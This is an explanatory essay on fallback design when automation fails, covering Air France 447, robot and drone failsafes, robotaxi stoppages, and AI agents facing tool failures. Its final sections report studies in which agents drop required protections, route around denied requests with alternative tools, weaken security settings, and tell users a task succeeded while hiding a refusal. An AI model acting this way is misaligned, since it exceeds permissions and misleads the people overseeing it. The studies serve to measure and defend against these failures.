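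BEA does not rank these contributions. Its list of causes begins with the speed readings, but most of it concerns the crew, who made inputs that destabilised the aircraft, did not connect the lost speeds with the procedure, and did not recognise the stall. BEA attributes those failures partly to training, cockpit displays and the neglected lessons of earlier flights. It also notes that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning in similar events found it surprising and irrelevant, so another crew might well have ignored the first warnings too.

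The BEA's most useful conclusion is that the fallback plan assumed pilots would first stabilise the aircraft, then diagnose the fault, and then find the right procedure. On flight 447 the pilots did not stabilise the aircraft, which made the other two steps nearly impossible. The plan relied on pilots to prevent a stall once the automatic protection was lost, but no one had checked that they could do this reliably when surprised at high altitude.

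### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), 26 years before the accident. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers often see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Those tend to be the abnormal cases, so the operator handles only the hardest part of the job without getting any practice on the easier part.

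Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to move a control and when. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may therefore handle the controls like a beginner when it fails. Such an operator tends to overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether the swings that follow come from the fault or from their own handling. Something is usually wrong with the process by then, so they need more skill than usual.

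Operators also need time to understand what a process is doing. Bainbridge observed that those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over from an automatic system immediately can act only on minimal information. Watching the system beforehand does not solve this, because even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

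Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast the process fails and whether it can stop. If shutting down is cheap and simple, it should happen automatically. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead, and well-rehearsed responses can give the pilots time to think. She concluded that nobody should build a process that can fail within seconds if no automatic response is reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a controller that quietly compensates for a developing fault hides it until it is too late. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, since they get the least experience of handling failures.

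Much of Bainbridge's argument fits flight 447. The large roll inputs resemble her overcorrecting operator, and the cockpit screen did not make the speed sensors' failure obvious. She describes skills fading through disuse, but the copilots had never had the chance to learn to fly by hand in cruise. She anticipated this too, warning that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators and that later generations would lack their skills. Her argument puts less stress on another difficulty the pilots faced. The aircraft's response to the stick changed at the moment of the handover, so even a well-practised pilot would have had to adapt.

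Bainbridge's argument draws on studies of skill, memory and attention, and does not establish how often takeovers fail. The thirteen other flights are evidence against the idea that they usually do. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) builds on her work to argue that designers are wrong to treat variation in human performance only as a liability, because most safety measures depend on people adapting. The crews who ignored the official procedure and still flew safely are a good example, but the same freedom to improvise allowed the pilot of flight 447 to keep pulling back on the stick.

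### What carries over to software agents

Software has no startle reflex, and a trained model does not lose skills through disuse between emergencies. But like the copilots, it may lack the necessary skill from the start if its training never covered the situation.

An agent can lose information and protection together without any human involvement. Suppose a company's labelling service marks which files are confidential. An agent reads the labels when deciding what to send, and a filter uses the same labels to block confidential uploads. If the service crashes and the filter fails open, the agent can no longer tell which files are confidential just as the filter stops blocking them. A test that disabled only the filter would miss this danger, because the agent could still read the labels. A safer fallback would work without the labels, for example by blocking every external upload until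 the service returned. This has the same advantage as flying by nose angle and thrust when the speed is unknown.

Like the A330's handling near a stall, an agent's permissions may be acceptable only while a protection is working. For example, a company might let an agent edit an entire customer database because an automatic checker reviews each change. If the checker fails, the agent may keep that access without the review that justified it. Designers can look for such cases by listing the permissions that each protection justifies, and can then make those permissions lapse when the protection fails.

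Monitoring software can fail like the stall warning that stopped as the stall deepened. An alert that fires when more than 5 percent of payments fail may stop when the payment system stops sending data. An agent that assumes the problem is fixed whenever the alert stops could then undo a correct repair if the repair restores the data and sets off the alert again. A monitor should report missing data as its own condition, separate from "normal" and "alarm".

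Many software agents face less time pressure than the pilots, who could not stop in mid-air. These agents can leave a task unfinished for an hour with little harm, so under Bainbridge's advice they should shut down automatically. However, an agent that has stopped halfway through moving a database may be in a situation closer to the pilots'.

Bainbridge's concern about handover also applies to people who supervise agents. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it to office work, where agents do the job and a person monitors them and steps in if something goes wrong. Someone called in to help a failing agent, whether at a desk or in a remote assistance centre, is more like the captain of flight 447 than the copilots. The captain had not seen how the trouble began, and he arrived to find contradictory instruments and two colleagues who told him they had lost control and tried everything.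 BEA thinks he would have had to question them about the sequence of events to make a diagnosis, and there was no time. An agent that keeps a log can supply that sequence at once, including what failed and when, what the agent has already tried, and which protections are off.

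## Stopping, retreating or asking for help

Unlike flight 447, most robots and cars can stop, so stopping is the obvious fallback for their designers. A machine can also hold its position under power, retreat to a safer place, or ask a person what to do.

Neither stopping, retreating nor asking for help is safe in every situation. Suppose a delivery robot stops whenever its camera fails. That works well on a pavement, but on a level crossing it could leave the robot in the path of a train. If its designers make it keep moving instead, it will clear the crossing but may run into someone on the pavement. The robot could choose based on where it is, but it may need the failed camera to work that out.

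### Robot failsafes and what defeats them

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off.

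Cutting the power is a safe way to stop a conveyor belt, which is harmless once it stops moving. A legged robot needs its motors to stand, so cutting the power makes it collapse, perhaps down a staircase or onto the person who pressed the button. Boston Dynamics therefore lets programmers of its four-legged robot Spot choose between cutting power to the motors immediately and letting the robot settle on the ground first. An industrial arm usually has brakes that clamp its joints when the power is cut, but a gripper that holds its load with a vacuum or an electromagnet may still drop it.

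A controlled stop avoids the fall, but it needs time, distance, and a working controller and brakes. If the controller has failed, or someone is already closer than the stopping distance, cutting the power may be better.

Holding position keeps a lifted load in the air and a legged robot on its feet. It fails when the position itself is causing harm, such as when an arm has pinned someone against a wall. Staying put can also harm a pedestrian trapped under a robotaxi, although driving off was far worse in the Cruise crash. A drone holds position by hovering, which drains the battery and usually requires a satellite fix. Without the fix, the drone drifts with the wind.

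Many drones retreat when they lose their radio link. A typical return-to-home function records the take-off point, waits a few seconds after the link drops, climbs to a preset height, flies straight back and lands. The function fails if a building in the way is taller than the preset height, or if the headwind is faster than the drone can fly. If the drone took off from a boat that has since moved, it may land in the water.

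The retreat can also fail to start. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators during a test flight in Maryland. It should have turned back by itself, but because of a software fault it flew on for about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before the operators regained control and landed it.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch examined a more dangerous case at Goodwood, in southern England, in July 2019. The remote pilot of the Alauda Airspeeder, a 95-kilogram demonstration drone, lost control of it and operated the kill switch, which had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, and stayed up until its battery ran out. It fell in a field about 40 metres from occupied houses and injured nobody. Cutting the power is a drone's crudest failsafe,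 because the drone drops from wherever it is. That might well have been the right response over the display area, but the kill switch failed, and the drone fell from wherever it was when the battery ran out.

### The minimal risk condition

For an automated car, the safe state is the minimal risk condition, which the Cruise car was trying to reach when it pulled over. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the industry's levels of driving automation, a car may reach it by stopping in its current path, leaving the active lane, or driving back to a depot. The right choice depends on the fault and the surroundings. *Minimal risk condition*, a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt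 at once.

A damaged car can stop in its lane with little more than brakes and some idea of what is behind it. It can do this within seconds, but it then sits in the path of traffic, where other drivers may hit it or get stuck. Pulling over leaves the car in a better place, but it requires working steering, a view of the next lane and a map or camera that shows where the road ends. The car also has to keep moving while something is wrong, and a serious fault is likely to disable the sensors it needs to pull over.

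The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described the problem this creates for defining a minimal risk condition (Stanford CIS, 2022). If the condition is whatever stop the car can make with its remaining equipment, every car that stops has achieved it. But J3016 uses the ability to reach this condition to distinguish level 3 automation, where a human must be ready to take over, from level 4, where the system reaches it unaided. Under that definition, a system that can only stop in its own lane would qualify as level 4, and level 3 would no longer be a separate level.

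Smith distinguishes the *attainable* condition, which is the best the car can do given everything that is broken, including its driving system, from the *expected* condition, which is what a working driving system could have done with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks the road, both conditions may be a stop in lane. If the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find the shoulder, a stop in lane may still be the best it can do. But the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the system has failed. The car should still make the attainable stop, since a bad stop is better than none. Smith concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a part such as a brake actuator could belong to either. The distinction is still useful because it lets a regulator record a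 design failure even when the damaged car acted sensibly.

The European Union's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the term much as SAE does but also allows a second step. Once the car has stopped, a remote operator may ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 kilometres per hour, using whatever functions still work. The driving system controls the car throughout. If an operator is available, the fallback can therefore continue after the car stops in its lane.

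The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended those rules in March 2026 without changing the definition. It adds requirements for automated valet parking, including that the system go directly to the minimal risk condition when it recognises damage or misuse. Stopping immediately is much less risky in a car park, where the rules cap the speed at 30 kilometres per hour, than on a motorway.

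The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules take two legal forms, a global technical regulation and a parallel UN Regulation No. 185. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

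The new rules use the term *mitigated* risk condition, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company. The name partly answers Koopman's complaint that "minimal" implies more than the standard requires. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that the requirements establish when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. The guidance's examples include stopping in lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway and in the nearest parking spot. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

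GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April 2026 comment in which SAE pointed out a gap in the drafts' reporting rules. Manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach the condition when it was necessary, but would not have to report reaching it in an unsafe place, a phrase the regulation does not define. In another comment from the same day, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE argued that a car leaving the conditions it was built for must aim for a safe and lawful stopping place. If the final rules keep both features, the statistics could count a car as a success when it aims for the kerb but stops in the middle of a junction.

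### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars there, and many of them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes the mayor, Daniel Lurie, who had heard that the cars were blocking some emergency vehicles. He phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

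Waymo had already designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the outage, explains that a car may occasionally ask a person to confirm its choice. J3016 calls this remote assistance, in which the person gives information or advice but does not drive. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object that looks too big to drive over, and a remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that it is an empty bag.

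Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The requests backed up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and found them effective in smaller outages.

The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark signal. They do not give a failure rate, because Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited. With 1,000 cars in the city, each car averaged only about seven crossings.

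Waymo's account supports the explanation that the cars' requests for help exceeded the company's capacity to sort and answer them. Before Waymo gave that account, outside experts had suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff, because the blackout had also disrupted mobile networks. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* listed both possibilities and a third, that the staff could reach the cars but couldn't suggest anything the cars' software would accept. Waymo didn't mention network trouble, so a poor connection may still have made the delays worse.

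Waymo first had its cars retreat. It told them to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic. For future outages, it is giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures, closer coordination with the city and updated training for first responders.

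The software change makes sense for this failure. When a car encounters a single dark signal on an ordinary day, its cameras may have missed something, so it is reasonable to ask a human to check. When the whole district is known to have lost power, dark signals are expected and human confirmation adds little. Sending news of the outage to the fleet can replace thousands of separate confirmation requests. But fewer confirmations also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake, and the update helps only in emergencies that resemble a power cut.

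Driverless cars can also fail by not stopping when they should. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing the traffic. The report does not connect these incidents with the blackout update, but they show why a company cannot fix blocked streets simply by making its cars less likely to stop.

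Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. He told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure. Both think operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

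Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that waits for advice by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car independently. He thinks Waymo should be much more open about what happened and why, including what it does not yet know.

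### How a backlog grows

The arithmetic of an overloaded help desk is simple. Suppose a large robotaxi fleet normally sends 1,200 requests an hour, and its remote staff can answer 2,400. On an ordinary day, half of the capacity is spare. Then a blackout raises the requests to 3,000 an hour. The staff fall behind by 600 requests every hour, so after one hour 600 cars are waiting. At 2,400 answers an hour, a car that joins the queue at that point waits

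600 / 2,400 = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes.

After three hours, 1,800 cars are waiting and the delay is 45 minutes. When the power returns and requests fall back to 1,200 an hour, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 1,200 cars an hour, so clearing it takes another hour and a half.

The staff in this example answer only four fifths of the requests as fast as they arrive. The fallback fails because the other fifth pile up in a queue, which a report on the average time staff spend on each request would not show. Hiring a quarter more staff or having the software send a fifth fewer requests would stop the queue from growing, but neither would leave any margin for a short surge in requests or a slowdown in answering them.

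In a real queue, a waiting car sends no further requests, which limits the backlog. But it can also block the cars behind it, including other robotaxis, which may then need help too. Smith suspects that ranking and assigning requests poorly could make delays even longer than limited capacity alone would. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, a car parked harmlessly at the kerb may get help before one that is blocking a fire engine.

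### The Wuhan stoppage

A second large stoppage followed on the evening of 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, where robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of the road and would not move. *Entity*, the AI Incident Database's page on Baidu, puts the number at 100 or more. The Chinese commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) gives 80 to 100 and places many of the cars on the city's ring roads, where drivers rear-ended several of them. The police reported no injuries.

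The commentary attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop in place. That may be right, and a customer service agent told one passenger that the network had failed, but the police said only that the initial finding was a system fault. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs.

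An unlocked door is a good last resort for passengers stopped on a quiet street, but not for those on an elevated expressway at night. One passenger told reporters about an on-screen message that help would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, opened the door and walked away. Another was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The commentary describes the emergency button and back-seat phone as useless there, and traffic police eventually rescued the passenger.

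Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. In July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was authorising robotaxis again after a suspension of several months. Apollo Go's cars returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mostly outlying districts away from the busiest roads.

If a lost connection stopped the cars in Wuhan, it would also have cut them off from the people who might have moved them, so more remote staff would not have helped. In San Francisco, Waymo's staff were still working through a queue, though slowly.

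### One car or a thousand

When a shared cause makes many cars stop in lane at once, the harm grows faster than the number of cars. One stopped car is a nuisance that other drivers can go around, but five can close a junction to everyone, including ambulances. Engineers who test the stop on one car at a time won't see this effect and may reasonably judge the stop safe.

The average time cars spend in fallback doesn't show whether they stop together. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 spends 0.1 percent of its time stopped in a lane. On average, one car is stopped at any moment. If the stops are independent, the chance of finding ten or more cars stopped at the same moment is about one in ten million. If a single shared cause stops every car at once, the average is the same, but the entire fleet is stopped for almost nine hours a year and no car is stopped the rest of the time. The share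 of time in fallback, q, is the same in both cases, but the harm per hour in fallback, h_fallback, differs because it depends on how many other cars are in fallback at the same time.

One problem can make many cars in a fleet stop at once, because they run the same software, read the same map, use the same mobile networks and call the same remote staff. Retreating can fail in the same way, for example if a hundred cars head for one depot or a group of drones returns to the same point at the same height. Waymo addressed this by bringing its cars back in waves.

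Crash statistics leave out most of the harm caused by cars that stop and block streets. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, up to June 2026. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't count a patient whose ambulance arrives late because of a blocked street.

### Rules for robotaxis in emergencies

Regulators have started to treat blocking emergency crews as an offence in itself. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) describes new state rules that require licences, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets, after robotaxis obstructed first responders. In July, NHTSA warned companies to prevent such obstruction and wanted changes by the end of the month (*NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, KPRC AM 950, 2026). In October, *California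 will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported that companies would be penalised if their cars blocked first responders for more than 30 minutes.

A penalty gives companies a reason to care about harm that their crash figures leave out. But thirty minutes is a long time for someone whose heart has stopped or whose house is on fire, so the limit is more plausible as a test of whether a company can recover a stranded car than as a measure of acceptable delay. In the invented backlog, the 15-minute wait after the first hour would not breach the limit, and a company could delay many emergency vehicles by 20 minutes each without paying anything.

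Emergency plans, such as those Texas requires, can address failures with a shared cause if they cover the loss of the whole fleet. Smith wants the plans to cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants and recovery crews. He also wants local officials to help write them, because they know the streets but have little power over the companies.

China's draft national standard, completed in June 2026, addresses the weakness that the Wuhan stoppage appeared to expose. According to the commentary on the stoppage, the standard requires a car to carry out a reasonable response with its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Manufacturers could no longer count a call for help as a complete fallback. But if "reasonable" includes stopping in the current lane, a fleet could meet the requirement and still block the same ring roads. A stricter version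 would require each car to reach the kerb or the next exit without a connection whenever its sensors and the road allow, which is close to Smith's expected condition.

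## What AI agents do when a tool fails or a request is refused

A robotaxi that loses its connection can stop, pull over or keep driving without help. A software agent that loses a tool usually has more choices, because it can call other tools and often write its own programs. It can also usually stop without causing much harm, but agents often carry on. Whether they should depends on why the tool failed and what the replacement tool or program does.

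### How a failure reaches the model

A language-model agent works in a loop. A program called the host sends the model the conversation so far, and the model returns a tool call, such as a request to move a file. The host runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation as text and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of a tool call.

When a tool fails, the host adds the error message to the conversation in the same way. Unless the developers have added them, there is no alarm and no separate controller to take over. The model's next reply may repeat the call, change it, call another tool, set out a new plan or tell the user that the task has failed. That single reply, often based on one line of text, determines both whether the agent falls back and what it does instead, whereas Airbus engineers decided years in advance when an A330 should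 leave normal law.

The right response to a failed tool call depends on the kind of error, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes four. After a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, the agent should make the same call again. If the error message identifies a mistake in the call, the agent should correct it. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. A missing file is ambiguous, because the agent may have looked in the wrong folder or the file may never have existed. Retrying also carries a risk, because a call that timed out may still have taken effect. For example, if a payment went through just before the connection dropped, retrying would make the payment twice.

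Models often miss the simplest of these responses, which is to repeat a call after a temporary error. When Woo and colleagues tested six mid-sized open models with such an error, five repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases, and one of those five never did. Restating the error more prominently, with a sentence of advice, can help. On one benchmark, this raised success after explicit errors by 14 percentage points for small models and about 10 for larger ones, but on another it made no measurable difference.

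Agents are worse at noticing failures that produce no error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), three kinds of fault produced an error message, and agents detected them at almost identical rates. They detected a fourth kind, which produced no message, 32 percentage points less often.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) modelled their faults on problem reports from 1,774 public projects that supply tools to agents. About 70 percent of the failures in those reports produced an explicit error. About nine in ten were permanent, so a retry would not have helped, though people probably report lasting faults more often than brief ones. Agents finished about 93 percent of 450 runs with this mix of faults, but their average score for completing the task fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters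 kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion.

### Finishing the task without its protections

A run that finishes after a fault can also be unsafe. Suppose an agent has to back up a file before editing it, and the backup service fails. The agent can use any other copying tool, as long as it copies the file before editing it. If it edits first, the backup will contain the edited version and the original will be lost. Neither the finished output nor an unordered list of the tools used would reveal the problem.

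Ma and colleagues therefore scored completion and protection separately. In their main experiment, seven models attempted twelve tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. The tasks involved changing files, uploading them or querying databases. In one condition everything worked, in another faults occurred at random, and in the third the protective service failed. The researchers judged each run by checking the files, uploads and queries, and ignored what the agents reported.

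When the protective service failed, agents acted without the protection in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally. With random faults, they did so in 9 of 247. Part of that gap may be due to differences in how often agents ran into a fault. Agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where they acted without the protection, so a test that counted only finished tasks would have passed those 39.

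Agents kept their protections in just over half of the runs. In 41 runs, the agent dropped the protection after the fault. The overall loss rate of 49.4 percent also includes runs in which agents skipped a required step without being prompted by a fault. Excluding the losses that followed a fault, the rate is about the same in all three conditions, so the faults added to an existing problem.

Which mode is "weakest" therefore depends on which of the two meanings is used. An agent was about one and a half times as likely to act unprotected when its protective service was broken as when it was working. But if such services failed in one run in a hundred, those runs would account for less than 2 percent of all unprotected actions by these agents as a group, and the rest would happen in normal operation.

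The results differed widely between models, so a company could learn little about its own agent from the group average. Breaking the protective service raised the rate of unprotected actions by 58 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 28 for GPT-4o mini and 22 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it skipped protections from the outset in 25 of 36 runs. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36.

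Ma and colleagues then ran 1,296 more tests with four of the models to see what made agents drop protections more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once before recovering, and in 20 of 36 when it failed three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend and usually dropped the protection after the first failure. The wording of the status made little difference. Agents dropped protections in 30 to 34 percent of runs whether the service reported a failure, an incomplete check or an unknown result. In 68 runs they carried on even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing, so better information alone will not fix the problem.

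An attacker could also cause the fault deliberately. Someone who can overload a scanning service could make the agent upload a file unscanned without sending it any instructions, so a filter for malicious instructions would not catch the attack.

### A much higher count

Ordinary errors had worse effects in another set of experiments. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from several companies on simple tasks with simulated obstacles such as missing files, missing permissions and rate limits. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agent did at least one thing that the researchers rated as a medium or severe risk, such as searching well beyond the task, contacting strangers, weakening a security setting or reporting something false. The agents left about half of this behaviour out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without an error, the researchers used the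 same method and found one medium risk and no severe ones.

This rate is much higher than 41 in 249 for several reasons. Jha and colleagues used a broader definition of unsafe behaviour, and counted actions that an agent planned or attempted but did not complete. They also gave most of the agents full access to the test machine's files and command line. In some scenarios the requested file did not exist, so the only acceptable outcome was for the agent to stop and report that it was missing. A language model labelled the runs. A second model agreed with it 82 percent of the time on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour, which is decent but leaves room for error.

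In runs without faults, agents in the study by Ma and colleagues went wrong a third of the time, while those in the study by Jha and colleagues almost never did. Every task that Ma and colleagues set contained a sensitive action with a required check, which an agent could skip even when nothing had failed. One of the tasks in the study by Jha and colleagues was summarising a file, which gives an agent few ways to do harm until something blocks it. Fallback seems to be much more of a weak point when the normal task is harmless than when it is already risky.

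Newer and larger OpenAI models showed more of certain unsafe behaviours, especially those that take skill. Giving a model more time to reason did not reduce the rate. The trend is only suggestive, because the samples for models other than GPT-5 were small, but it is a reason not to assume that better models will solve the problem by themselves.

### A check that stays with the action

If an agent can choose its own route, a check built into one route protects only that route. Ma and colleagues designed ARGUS, which attaches each check to the effect instead. The rule "run the scanner, then the uploader" becomes "no file leaves unless someone has scanned its current contents and authorized its destination".

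Before each sensitive action, ARGUS looks up the set O of requirements that the host's rules attach to it. It then works out which of them are outstanding:

U = {o in O : no valid evidence for o}

The action goes ahead only if U is empty. For the upload, O contains a scan and an authorization. If the scanner fails when the agent already has the authorization, U contains only the scan, so the agent can keep the authorization and look for another scanner. If the second scanner passes the file, U is empty and the upload can proceed. If the file changes after that, the scan evidence no longer matches its contents, and the scan goes back into U. The agent cannot remove a requirement from O, and calling a scanner does not count as evidence that a scan took place.

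The agent can also propose a whole new plan. ARGUS tests the plan on copies of the files and rejects it if any step would break a requirement, for example by copying a file after editing it. Approval covers one use and lapses if anything relevant changes before then. ARGUS then checks each step again just before it takes effect.

Ma and colleagues tested this in 864 runs with four models. In half of the runs, a protective service failed the first three times an agent called it. A third of the runs had no defence, a third had a gate that blocked unprotected actions, and a third had the same gate with guidance on how to meet the requirement. Agents lost protections 97 times in the runs without a defence and never in the 576 runs with a gate. A working gate should produce that result, so it mostly confirms that the software worked as intended.

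The number of tasks the agents could still finish is more informative. With the service failing and no defence, Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks, but only 7 of them with protections in place. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks behind a gate that only blocked, and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while Qwen Plus gained little. The agents had the same recovery tools with and without guidance and submitted few formal plans, so most of the benefit seems to have come from telling them what was missing.

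An approval can also go out of date while an agent is recovering. In scripted tests without a language model, the researchers revoked or changed an authorization after recovery had begun. A version of ARGUS that checked authority only at the start let through all 112 operations that relied on the old permission. A version that checked again at the moment of action stopped all 112 and still allowed legitimate recovery.

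ARGUS has two main limits. It protects only actions that pass through it, so any tool not connected to it is unguarded. Someone also has to write the requirements for each kind of action, which is easy for "scan before upload" and much harder for "do nothing the customer would object to".

### Faults and denials

So far the agent has had permission to do what the user asked and only had to work out how. After a refusal, it may not have that permission. If a storage fault stops an agent from moving a file into a folder, copying it there may be a sensible way to finish. But if company policy forbids the file to be in that folder, copying it there breaks the policy just as moving it would.

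A practical test is to ask whether the result would be acceptable if every tool were working. If it would be, as after a fault, the agent may look for another route that keeps the same protections. After a denial, the result would be unacceptable whichever tool the agent used, so the agent should stop and tell the user, who may be able to get permission.

The error text doesn't always settle which of the two has happened. A web service may refuse a request because it lacks an access token. Perhaps the token has expired, or perhaps nobody intended the agent to have one. Let p be the probability that the refusal was deliberate, b the benefit of finishing a permitted task, and c the harm of carrying out a forbidden one. Trying another route pays only if (1 − p)·b is larger than p·c, which means

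p < b/(b + c)

If the harm would be fifty times the benefit, the agent should look for another route only when it is at least 98 percent sure that the refusal was a fault. It can rarely be that sure from one line of text, so asking the user is usually much better than guessing.

Published guidance sometimes treats tool failures and refused requests as the same case. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), which is mainly about answers that agents invent after a failure, includes a recovery guide for a supervising model. After a permission error, the guide recommends using an alternative source or reporting that the information is unavailable. An alternative source is fine for a public weather forecast, but not for a colleague's medical file. Some benchmarks reward agents for working around access errors.

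### Helpful advice beside a refusal

Developers often put advice in error messages, such as the name of another tool to try. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, tested what happens when such advice appears next to a denial. They wrote 43 scenarios, from sharing files to paying invoices, in which the agent's first call fails but another tool could produce the same result. They varied only the stated reason for the failure and the advice, and tested nine low-cost models on the combinations.

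Without advice, every model was less likely to switch tools after a denial than after a fault, by 9 to 50 percentage points, though some still reached the denied result in up to 30 percent of runs. When the message gave no reason, the models carried on almost exactly as they did after a fault.

One sentence of advice raised the rate of violations after a denial in seven of the nine models, from between 3 and 30 percent to between 46 and 100 percent. With the advice, GPT-4o mini reached the denied result in every run. The advice did not have to be forceful, and for some models just the name of another tool was enough.

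The stakes made little difference either. Lian and colleagues rated 24 of the scenarios high-risk, including ones where the agent would export customer records or turn off a security control. With the advice present, the nine models together violated 62 percent of the high-risk denials and 48 percent of the low-risk ones, though only three scenarios were low-risk.

The advice had little effect on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek Flash, but they also followed it less often when it was correct. After a genuine fault, they recovered in 62 and 43 percent of runs, respectively, compared with 84 to 99 percent for the other seven models. No model in the study had both few violations and frequent recovery.

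The scenarios used simulated tools, so the researchers repeated one with real software and synthetic customer data. GPT-4o mini respected the denial in all ten runs without advice, but reached the forbidden result in nine of ten with advice. In each of those nine, it told the user the task had succeeded and did not mention the refusal. The host's log for such a run shows a refused call followed by permitted ones, so the policy appears to have worked.

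This is partly a design fault in the hosts. Lian and colleagues read the source code of three widely used hosts and found that a denial reaches the model in the same form as a technical error. The host has the information to distinguish the two but passes on only the text. They also collected 403 different denial messages from public policy files for one coding agent, and at least 62 suggested another way to continue. Most of that advice was harmless, but some appeared alongside a security rule.

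### Comparing the defences

A defence that blocks any second attempt would stop the violations but also keep agents from recovering after a fault. Lian and colleagues therefore measured both violations and recovery on four of the models, always with advice in the original error message. The table gives the percentage of runs in which agents carried out a denied high-risk action and the percentage in which they recovered from a genuine fault.

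| Defence | Violations of high-risk denials | Recovery from faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 83 |
| Remove advice from every error | 18 | 34 |
| Remove advice from denials only | 18 | 82 |
| Instruct the agent not to seek a denied result another way | 39 | 71 |
| The same instruction, with permission to recover from faults | 46 | 80 |
| Label the denial and its scope explicitly | 44 | 77 |
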